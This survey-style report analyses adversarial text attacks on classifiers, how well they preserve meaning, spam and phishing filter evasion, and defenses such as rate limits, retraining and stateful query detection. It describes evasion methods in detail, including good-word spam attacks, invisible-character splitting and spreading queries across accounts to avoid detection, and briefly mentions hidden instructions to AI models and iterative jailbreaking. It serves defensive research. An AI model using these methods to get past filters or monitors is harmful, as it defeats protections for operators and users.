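Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. The similarity between the original and altered texts must be at least 0.98. They chose both thresholds based on human ratings. A grammar checker also rejects any change that introduces an error. The table shows the results of their attacks on BERT.

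| Texts | Meaning rating, original → strict | Attack success rate, original → strict |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. A more thorough search with a genetic algorithm, under the same strict rules, raised it only to 12.0% and used 4,432 queries on average instead of 27.

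The strict rates probably understate how many valid adversarial texts exist, because the thresholds also reject some valid ones. TextFooler flipped the label of a lukewarm review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly changes the reviewer's opinion. The strict version found no acceptable change to that review. TextFooler's true rate of valid successes probably lies between 10.6% and 86.6%.

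### Readers' labels for label-only attacks

Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by having ten volunteers label the sentiment of altered texts. They took 50 original texts from each of two datasets and altered them with each of five label-only attacks on BERT. They also had GPT-4o label altered texts, but these came from attacks with smaller query budgets. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

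| Attack | Volunteers, short film reviews (100 queries) | GPT-4o, short film reviews (50 queries) | Volunteers, IMDB (700 queries) | GPT-4o, IMDB (400 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
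| No attack | Not measured | 91.5% | Not measured | 93.3% |

LBA did best in every column, but volunteers who read its altered short film reviews still chose the wrong label about 30% of the time. Long reviews keep their meaning better, presumably because the verdict appears in several places.

GPT-4o is a questionable judge of whether altered texts keep their meaning, because the random start alone made it misclassify 71.7% of short film reviews when Guo and colleagues attacked it directly. A wrong label from GPT-4o may therefore mean that the text has lost its meaning, or only that the altered words caused another language model to misclassify it. GPT-4o also rated just 38% of LBA's short film reviews and 16% of its news items as "fully understood", although it assigned 87% of those news items their original topic.

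Some attacks do much less damage to meaning. Na and colleagues had four people label 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. Each pair contained an original text and a version whose second half Q-FAKER had rewritten. The labelers' accuracy fell only from 97% to 94% on spam and from 84% to 82% on sensitive information. (The paper's description of the test names a toxicity dataset instead of the spam one.) They rated how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning at 3.8 out of 5, just below the threshold that Morris and colleagues set.

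*Effective faking of verbal deception detection* reports a 2025 experiment on deceptive statements altered to look truthful. 244 participants rated how realistic each statement was, given a summary of its content. The originals averaged 3.89, and two kinds of altered statement averaged 3.83 and 3.85, which is no meaningful difference. But a summary leaves out details, so this test could miss small changes in meaning.

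### Correcting the success rate

With 100 queries, LBA changed BERT's label on 93.57% of short film reviews. If the volunteers' result holds for all of these texts, the share of valid successes is

93.57% × 70.4% ≈ 66%

LBA uses its whole budget on every review, so the number of queries per valid success rises from 107 to 152. The same correction for IMDB, with 700 queries, gives a valid success rate of about 80% (88.81% × 90.6%). Short reviews therefore look harder to attack than IMDB reviews when the readers' labels count too, although they look easier when only the classifier's label counts.

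The 66% is a rough estimate. With only 50 texts, the standard error of the volunteers' result could be as large as 6.5 percentage points, so LBA's 2.9-point lead over LeapAttack could easily be due to chance.

The lack of a human score for the original reviews is a bigger problem. Some short reviews are ambiguous even before they are altered, and GPT-4o matched the official label on only 91.5% of the originals. If the volunteers would have matched the same share, the attack preserved 70.4/91.5 ≈ 77% of the labels they could recognize, and the corrected success rate rises to 72%.

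Guessing would push the estimate the other way, because someone who can make no sense of a review still picks the original label half the time when there are only two. If the volunteers always either recognized the sentiment or guessed, a score of 70.4% would mean that they recognized it in only 41% of cases. But if seven of the ten volunteers had chosen the original label for every review, the average would be about the same and the majority would have been right each time. Guo and colleagues report only the average, so the share of reviews that kept their label for most readers is unknown.

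### What similarity scores miss

Most papers rely on automatic similarity scores instead of human readers. In a 2024 competition on fooling misinformation detectors, the scores and human judges disagreed sharply. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used soft labels and many queries. It fooled a fact-checking version of RoBERTa nearly every time, with an average similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges, who mostly saw texts from attacks on this model, said that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

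BeamAttack takes its replacement words from a language model that predicts which words fit the surrounding sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The attack can also delete words, and Fazla and colleagues suspect that these deletions caused much of the nonsense in the altered texts. It submits the successful version with the highest similarity score, so its output tends to include texts whose scores are too high.

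BeamAttack did worse than the other entries. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains judges' verdicts on 680 texts from the competition. By majority verdict, 47% of the texts kept their meaning, 36% changed it and 17% made no sense. The judges' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People often disagree about whether a change preserves meaning, so no automatic score could match all of them.

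Texts with high similarity scores can also contain odd wording. One OASIS text that met the 0.9 similarity limit set by Chen and colleagues begins "smoothly speaking we're in all of me territory again". They don't print the original, which probably had "roughly speaking" or something similar. Another begins "coldly are now two signs", where the original presumably had "there are". Both sentences sound unnatural, but both reviews remain clearly unfavorable; the first complains that the lead actor "is no steve martin".

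A similarity score covers the whole text, so changing one decisive word has little effect on it, especially in a long review. Liang and colleagues compared six attacks on Yelp reviews. The attacks changed between 1.0% and 3.4% of the words, and their average similarity scores were all between 99.3% and 99.5%. It is hard to tell from scores this close which attack preserved the reviewers' opinions.

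A single word can affect whether an altered text keeps its meaning, as one of LBA's examples shows. A restaurant review praises service that is "almost always top notch and prompt", and LBA changes "notch" to "buttocks". The paper's text gives the replacement for "prompt" as "expeditious", but its table of examples has "uneducated". The sentence is garbled praise with "expeditious" but closer to an insult with "uneducated".

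### Why small budgets make the problem worse

Some attacks first replace words at random until the label flips, then use their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original, so with fewer queries they can repair less. On AG News, HQA-Attack changed 34% of the words with 100 queries and 15% with 300, while average similarity to the original rose from 0.72 to 0.86. The success rate doesn't reflect this difference, because the label flips before the repairs begin.

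Guo and colleagues had volunteers rate texts at only one budget per dataset, so the budget's effect on readers is inferred, though differences between attacks support the inference. On IMDB reviews, HLBB changed 20% of the words, and volunteers recovered the original label 64% of the time. The other four attacks changed 4% to 14% of the words, and volunteers recovered the label 87% to 91% of the time. On short film reviews, HLBB again changed the most words and had the lowest recovery rate, while LBA changed the fewest and had the highest.

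An attack that starts from the original text usually fails outright when its budget runs out, instead of leaving a half-repaired text. Liang and colleagues designed PivotAttack this way partly because they think starting from a heavily altered text wastes queries and lowers the quality of the result. But changing few words doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, because the words that most influence a sentiment classifier are often the ones that tell readers what the reviewer thought. Liang and colleagues had students assess PivotAttack's choice of words but not label the finished texts, so its success rates can't be corrected the way LBA's can.

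### Attackers who don't need natural wording

Strict similarity limits can also understate the risk. A spammer needs recipients to understand the offer and follow the link, which they may do despite clumsy English. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers need fewer constraints, such as people who share illegal copies of documents, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't care as long as they can still use it. The 10.6% success rate of the strict version of TextFooler underestimates how often such an attacker would succeed, because many of the texts it rejects would still work.

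A misspelled message can keep its full meaning while failing any test of grammar or natural wording, because readers can usually tell that "Artsit" means "Artist".

An attacker can also read the altered texts before using them. Someone who wants to post ten fake reviews can discard the nonsensical ones or fix them by hand, and needs only some extra queries. Checking by hand is less practical for a spammer with a million messages, who may nevertheless be able to reuse one good version many times.

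Other attackers have less freedom. A student trying to get a plagiarized essay past a detector needs grammatical sentences, because a teacher will read the essay, but synonym changes may be enough. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which covers attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports a test in which people had trouble spotting synonym replacements even after being told that the papers had been altered. Someone spreading a false claim can tolerate awkward wording but needs the claim to keep its meaning. Judges found that the meaning had changed in 63% of the BeamAttack texts they examined.

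## What happens against deployed systems that can limit and watch queries?

In nearly all experiments so far, nobody watched or tried to stop the attacker's queries. The operator of a real service can limit queries, withhold answers or block accounts with unusual activity. Spammers and the people who run spam filters have been adapting to each other for more than 20 years.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested attacks that add words typical of legitimate email to a spam message. These attacks leave the sales pitch intact, so they avoid most of the problems with meaning that affect synonym attacks. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users. One was a naive Bayes filter, which compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression.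 Both are linear classifiers, so adding a word with a negative weight lowers the spam score of any message.

An attacker who can't query the filter has to guess which words those are. Adding random dictionary words made messages more likely to be caught, because spammers already padded their messages with them. Common English words helped, but a typical message needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam worked better. With the best source of ordinary English for each filter, 112 words were enough for one and 149 for the other. But the best source for the naive Bayes filter, a set of Reuters news articles, was the worst for the maximum entropy filter, and an attacker without queries wouldn't know which source to use.

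An attacker who can query the filter first looks for the decision boundary, much as in Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers. They change an accepted message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. They then test dictionary words by adding one per query to the barely blocked version, and record each word that gets it through. A method that needs more queries also finds the strongest of these words by testing which ones can outweigh a word typical of spam.

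The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of queries in brackets. The filters returned only hard labels.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Any good words | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

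When not under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to attack with queries. It gives a few words very large weights, so an attacker who finds those words needs only a handful of them.

These query counts are higher than the 50 or 100 per text in recent experiments, but the spammer makes the queries only once, as when building a local copy of the classifier. The same word list works for every message until the operator changes the filter. Lowd and Meek consider even 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer with 10 million messages, whereas 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

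The spammer also needs a way to find out which messages get through. In a 2004 demonstration against POPFile, a filter that learns from one person's mail, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the email (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). He used the words from messages that got through to train a second filter. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Without feedback, adding random words had got only 0.04% of messages through.

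Graham-Cumming calls the attack impractical, and an email program that blocks remote images defeats it. The result is also less valuable against personal filters, since words that get past one user's filter may not get past another's. A filter shared by millions of users is a better target, and the spammer can open an account to send test messages to.

### What attackers do now

In February 2026, a phishing campaign began inserting invisible characters inside words such as "funding". The word looks normal to a reader, but a filter may process it as two fragments. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft found the campaign while looking for hidden instructions to AI models. Microsoft's search for such characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The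 volume peaked at 2.37 million messages a day, and heavy use lasted about three months.

The trick probably achieved little against Microsoft's filters. Microsoft says it flagged more than 99% of the messages using layers that didn't depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links. The rest could still amount to about 20,000 messages on the busiest days. The characters also made the campaign easier to detect, because they almost never occur in legitimate mail outside the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

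Microsoft's account mentions no probing. The messages went out through a commercial marketing platform that tracks clicks, so the senders could have compared versions and kept the one that did best. They could equally have copied the idea, since spammers have long used other invisible characters. DShield's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* calls them quite common in the bodies of phishing emails.

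Better evidence of probing comes from Google. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes from experience with Gmail that attackers constantly test classifiers with new inputs. He also describes underground services that check malicious files against every antivirus product before a customer uses them. This is trial and error with many queries, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the kind of search algorithms that researchers publish.

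Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for signs of such algorithms. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined phishing pages from a commercial detector that analyzes screenshots. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial. The most common tricks were restyled company names, blurred logos and cropped images. Some pages misspelled words, as in "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires a gradient, although the researchers concede that they can't yet prove how attackers made the pages.

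This sample also leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely. It contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, and no analyst would have looked at a page that the detector confidently misclassified. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) came closer to sampling successful attacks in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*. They studied ten months of phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies, but only those that recipients had recognized and reported.

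An attack can also avoid computing gradients and still make queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best. LBA and the other label-only attacks are more careful versions of this idea that also don't need the victim's gradients.

The resources an attack requires may explain why attackers rarely use more sophisticated methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that optimizing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognizable pattern. An algorithm that saves 50 queries per message doesn't make such a tool easier to build.

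### Tests on services and larger systems

Researchers have attacked commercial text services since at least 2019, when TextBugger was tested on several of them. SEP-Attack's more recent results against Google's and Alibaba's sentiment services show that such services are still vulnerable. BeamAttack's results in the 2024 CheckThat! competition are weak evidence of how it would perform against a service that hides scores or limits queries, because the competition did neither.

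In all these tests, the attacker only has to fool one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author at Meta, describe four layers of defense that a Facebook post has to get past. The first looks for automation and blocks attackers who send repeated queries within a short time. Another checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and another whether the user behaves like a spammer. Only then does a classifier examine the content. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attacker running LBA might therefore get a "blocked" answer that has nothing to do with the words in the post.

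In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors, each of which returned a probability, while keeping the pages looking the same to a reader. The contest ranked teams by most successes, then by fewest queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winning team had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed its mind when it saw how few the leaders were using. It relied on its knowledge of web pages instead. Its two members submitted their last entry on day 42, whereas the single person who came third had finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone hide much of an attack's real cost. (The winners deliberately waited to see what others did, so the 42 days overstate their work.)

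In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), Bethany, Choo and colleagues attacked four systems that check political claims. Each system searches for evidence, compares it with the claim and answers "true" or "false". The attacker sees only that answer and may submit ten versions of each claim.

The attack has GPT-4o rewrite the whole claim instead of swapping words. Two similarity scores and a separate check by GPT-4o must confirm that the meaning is unchanged. If the rewrite fails, a second copy of GPT-4o uses the earlier attempts and their results to revise the instructions for the next one. The table also shows a simpler version that makes up to ten attempts with the same instructions. The last column gives the success rate when a defense rewrites each submitted claim in plain language.

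| System | Accuracy before attack | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions | With plain-language defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The attack succeeds mostly because it gets ten attempts at a fluent rewrite. Learning from earlier attempts adds two to ten points, and part of that gain comes from the local checks on meaning and grammar, which need no queries. ClaimBuster is an older system that looks up evidence by matching words. Bethany and colleagues count its "not enough information" replies as errors, which makes ClaimBuster's result look worse.

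The attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and takes 45 to 90 seconds. At a 20% success rate, each claim that fools Perplexity costs about $1.50 to $2.50. Someone with one important claim to spread could easily afford this, but a spammer with a million different messages could not.

The success rates may be too high because the rewrites often hedge. Successful ones used more words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly". A false claim that crime doubled could become true if rewritten to say only that crime might have doubled. Bethany and colleagues used human ratings of 200 other pairs of claims to set their similarity thresholds, but nobody rated the successful rewrites.

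TextFooler and three other word- or character-level attacks did far worse, with at most 3.9% success against the three newer systems. This comparison is weak because Bethany and colleagues limited those attacks to ten queries against a surrogate, and an attacker can query their own model as often as they like.

### What defenses do to the attacker's budget

An operator can make each answer less useful, limit the number of answers, or change the classifier and its inputs. The table shows how these measures affect an attacker who depends on queries and one who prepares the text on a surrogate and sends only the finished version.

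| Defense | Attacker who uses queries | Attacker who sends no queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hide scores | Needs more queries | Unaffected |
| Delay or withhold answers | Needs more time, or can't continue | Unaffected |
| Limit the rate of queries | Needs more time or more accounts | Unaffected |
| Add random errors to answers | Has to repeat queries | Unaffected on average, or helped |
| Detect similar queries | Needs more accounts or less similar queries | Unaffected |
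| Retrain the classifier | Has to repeat earlier queries | May fail more often |
| Clean up inputs, check the sender | Has fewer useful changes to try | May fail more often |

**Hiding scores** is easy, as *TextDecepter* (2020) notes, which is why researchers developed label-only attacks. LimeAttack needed many more queries than TextFooler because it worked from labels alone, but LBA's success with small query budgets shows that hiding scores isn't enough when an attacker can change many words.

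Bursztein recommends delaying answers as well. LBA needs each label to choose the next query, so a one-day delay would spread 50 queries over 50 days. The attacker could work on many texts at once, though, and many honest customers need an immediate answer. Withholding answers altogether works for email, where the sender doesn't need to know what the filter decided. Graham-Cumming lists delivery-failure notices and error codes from the mail server among the signals an operator should cut off.

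**Rate limits** turn a query budget into a waiting time. If an attack needs Q queries and the attacker has A accounts with a limit of R queries a day each, it takes

Q / (A × R) days

Under a hypothetical limit of 20 queries a day per account, one account could finish a 50-query attack on its third day. Finding good words for the maximum entropy filter required 4,262 queries, which would take 213 days with one account but just over two days with 100. Such limits therefore most hinder attackers who can't get more accounts. Bursztein says widespread rate limiting has driven a black market in accounts and internet addresses. Facebook gives suspicious accounts a lower limit, which makes bought accounts less useful.

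**Random errors** offer limited protection. Suppose the filter gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently for each query. An attacker who sends every text three times and takes the majority answer gets the wrong label only 2.8% of the time, or 0.9% with five repeats. The attack then needs three to five times as many queries, but the filter also mislabels 10% of everyone else's messages and lets one in ten spam messages through unaltered.

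Adding errors only near the decision boundary would do less damage to ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek warn that this could help the attacker, because inconsistent answers reveal that a text is close to the boundary. An operator could also make exact repeats useless by giving identical texts the same random answer, so the attacker would have to send slightly different versions.

**Retraining** was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers could add up to 100 words from a list of good words, the maximum entropy filter let through more than 99% of the spam it had been blocking. After retraining on messages altered in this way, it blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack. However, the test used the same word list before and after retraining, and a real spammer could query the new filter to make a new list. Retraining therefore forces the attacker to repeat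 the preparatory queries and leaves less time to use the resulting list, but it doesn't remove the weakness. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Adversarial training applies the same idea before an attack, by adding altered texts to the training data. It works best against the attack that produced those texts, which is why the adversarially trained BERT that Hou and colleagues tested resisted TextFooler much better than it resisted TextGrad.

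**Cleaning up inputs** reduces what the attacker can change. Removing invisible characters before classifying a message restores a word like "funding" that the attacker had split with them. Microsoft's filters can also convert the message to an image and extract the text from it, which recovers the text as a person would see it. For the fact-checking systems, rewriting claims in plain language cut the attack's success by 40% to 65%. But this test used adversarial claims written before the defense existed. An attacker who queried the defended system could probably find some that still work after simplification.

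### How does stateful detection work?

An ordinary classifier processes each query without any record of earlier ones. A stateful defense checks for runs of similar queries, which most query-based attacks produce but ordinary customers rarely send. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of such a defense as a store of past queries, a way of turning each query into features, and a similarity threshold. The defense compares each new query with those in the store. If the new query is too similar to a stored one, the defense can reject it or ban the account.

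*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for images. Its defense uses a neural network trained to recognize similar queries, and it easily detected the best attacks of the time. *Blacklight* (2020) compares short fingerprints of the images instead, which makes it fast enough for a large service. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, while the attacks needed several thousand to succeed.

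The 2019 paper itself proposes "query blinding", which disguises queries so that they no longer resemble one another but their answers remain useful. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published OARS, an attack that adapts to the defense. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that such attacks adjust the size and direction of each change to keep the similarity between queries below the threshold. This work also concerns images.

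Lowering the threshold catches more of these attacks but raises more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) adds a second test of how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries. During an attack, the scores follow a pattern that they don't follow during ordinary use. The operator can use this test even if customers see only labels. On mixtures of harmless and malicious queries, the test reduced the false alarm rate from 42% to 6% and caught every attack.

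Even a 6% false alarm rate is high when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million customers, 100 of whom are attackers, and the false alarm rate applies to each customer. The detector would flag all 100 attackers and about 60,000 honest customers, so only about one flagged account in 600 would belong to an attacker. An operator couldn't ban people on that evidence, but could slow down their queries or ask them to solve a puzzle.

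#### Would it work for text?

Tests on text classifiers are hard to find, so what follows is an estimate based on how the attacks work. The simplest measure of similarity is the share of words that two queries have in common, position by position. If two versions of an n-word text differ in d places, it is

(n − d) / n

Deletion scoring would be easy to catch, because each query is missing only one word of the original. Label-only attacks would also stand out, because they usually change or restore a word or two at a time. With a threshold of 0.9, an attacker with a 215-word review would have to change at least 22 words between any two queries to avoid detection. An image attack can adjust its step size in response to a threshold, but changing 22 words at once makes it hard to tell which of them affected the label, so the attacker would need more queries to learn the same amount.

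Rewriting whole sentences evades this kind of comparison. The successful rewrites by Bethany and colleagues differed by an average of 70 to 86 single-character edits from the original claims, which were only about 103 characters long. To catch these rewrites, the operator would have to compare meanings instead of words, but honest users often send texts with the same meaning. A spam filter receives thousands of nearly identical copies of a newsletter, and many people may ask a fact-checking service about the same rumor. The safety filters of AI assistants face the same difficulty, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026).

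Using several accounts is an even simpler way around the defense. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) assumes for simplicity that all of an attacker's queries come from one user. Its detector compares each new query with the last k queries and cannot raise an alarm until it has received k + 1 queries. If k is 10 and the service keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker could split a 50-query attack evenly among five accounts without triggering an alarm. A record shared by all accounts would close this gap, but the detector would then also compare honest customers' queries with one another, which increases false alarms.

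### Attacks that leave nothing to detect

Stateful detection can also push attackers toward copying the classifier. Some copying methods create each new query by slightly changing an earlier one, and stateful defenses can catch those. But Krishna and colleagues copied a sentiment classifier with unrelated passages from Wikipedia, which wouldn't look like variations on one text. Rate limits work better against copying because it takes thousands of queries. At 20 queries a day, the 7,098 that He and colleagues used for their smallest copy would take one account almost a year.

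An attacker who can download a suitable surrogate avoids even that. The operator sees one message from them and has no earlier queries to count or compare. Hiding scores doesn't help either, since the attacker never asked for any. Lowd and Meek's list of 149 words, which got half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter without any queries, would work just as well against a service that allows no test messages.

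Defenses against such messages have to work on the first attempt. Retraining helps if earlier messages used the same trick, and cleaning up the input helps if the operator knows which changes to undo. Checks on the sender and the links don't depend on the wording, so swapping synonyms can't defeat them. These checks are less useful for a film review or a political claim, where an honest-looking account may post a text with no links and the wording is most of the evidence the classifier has.
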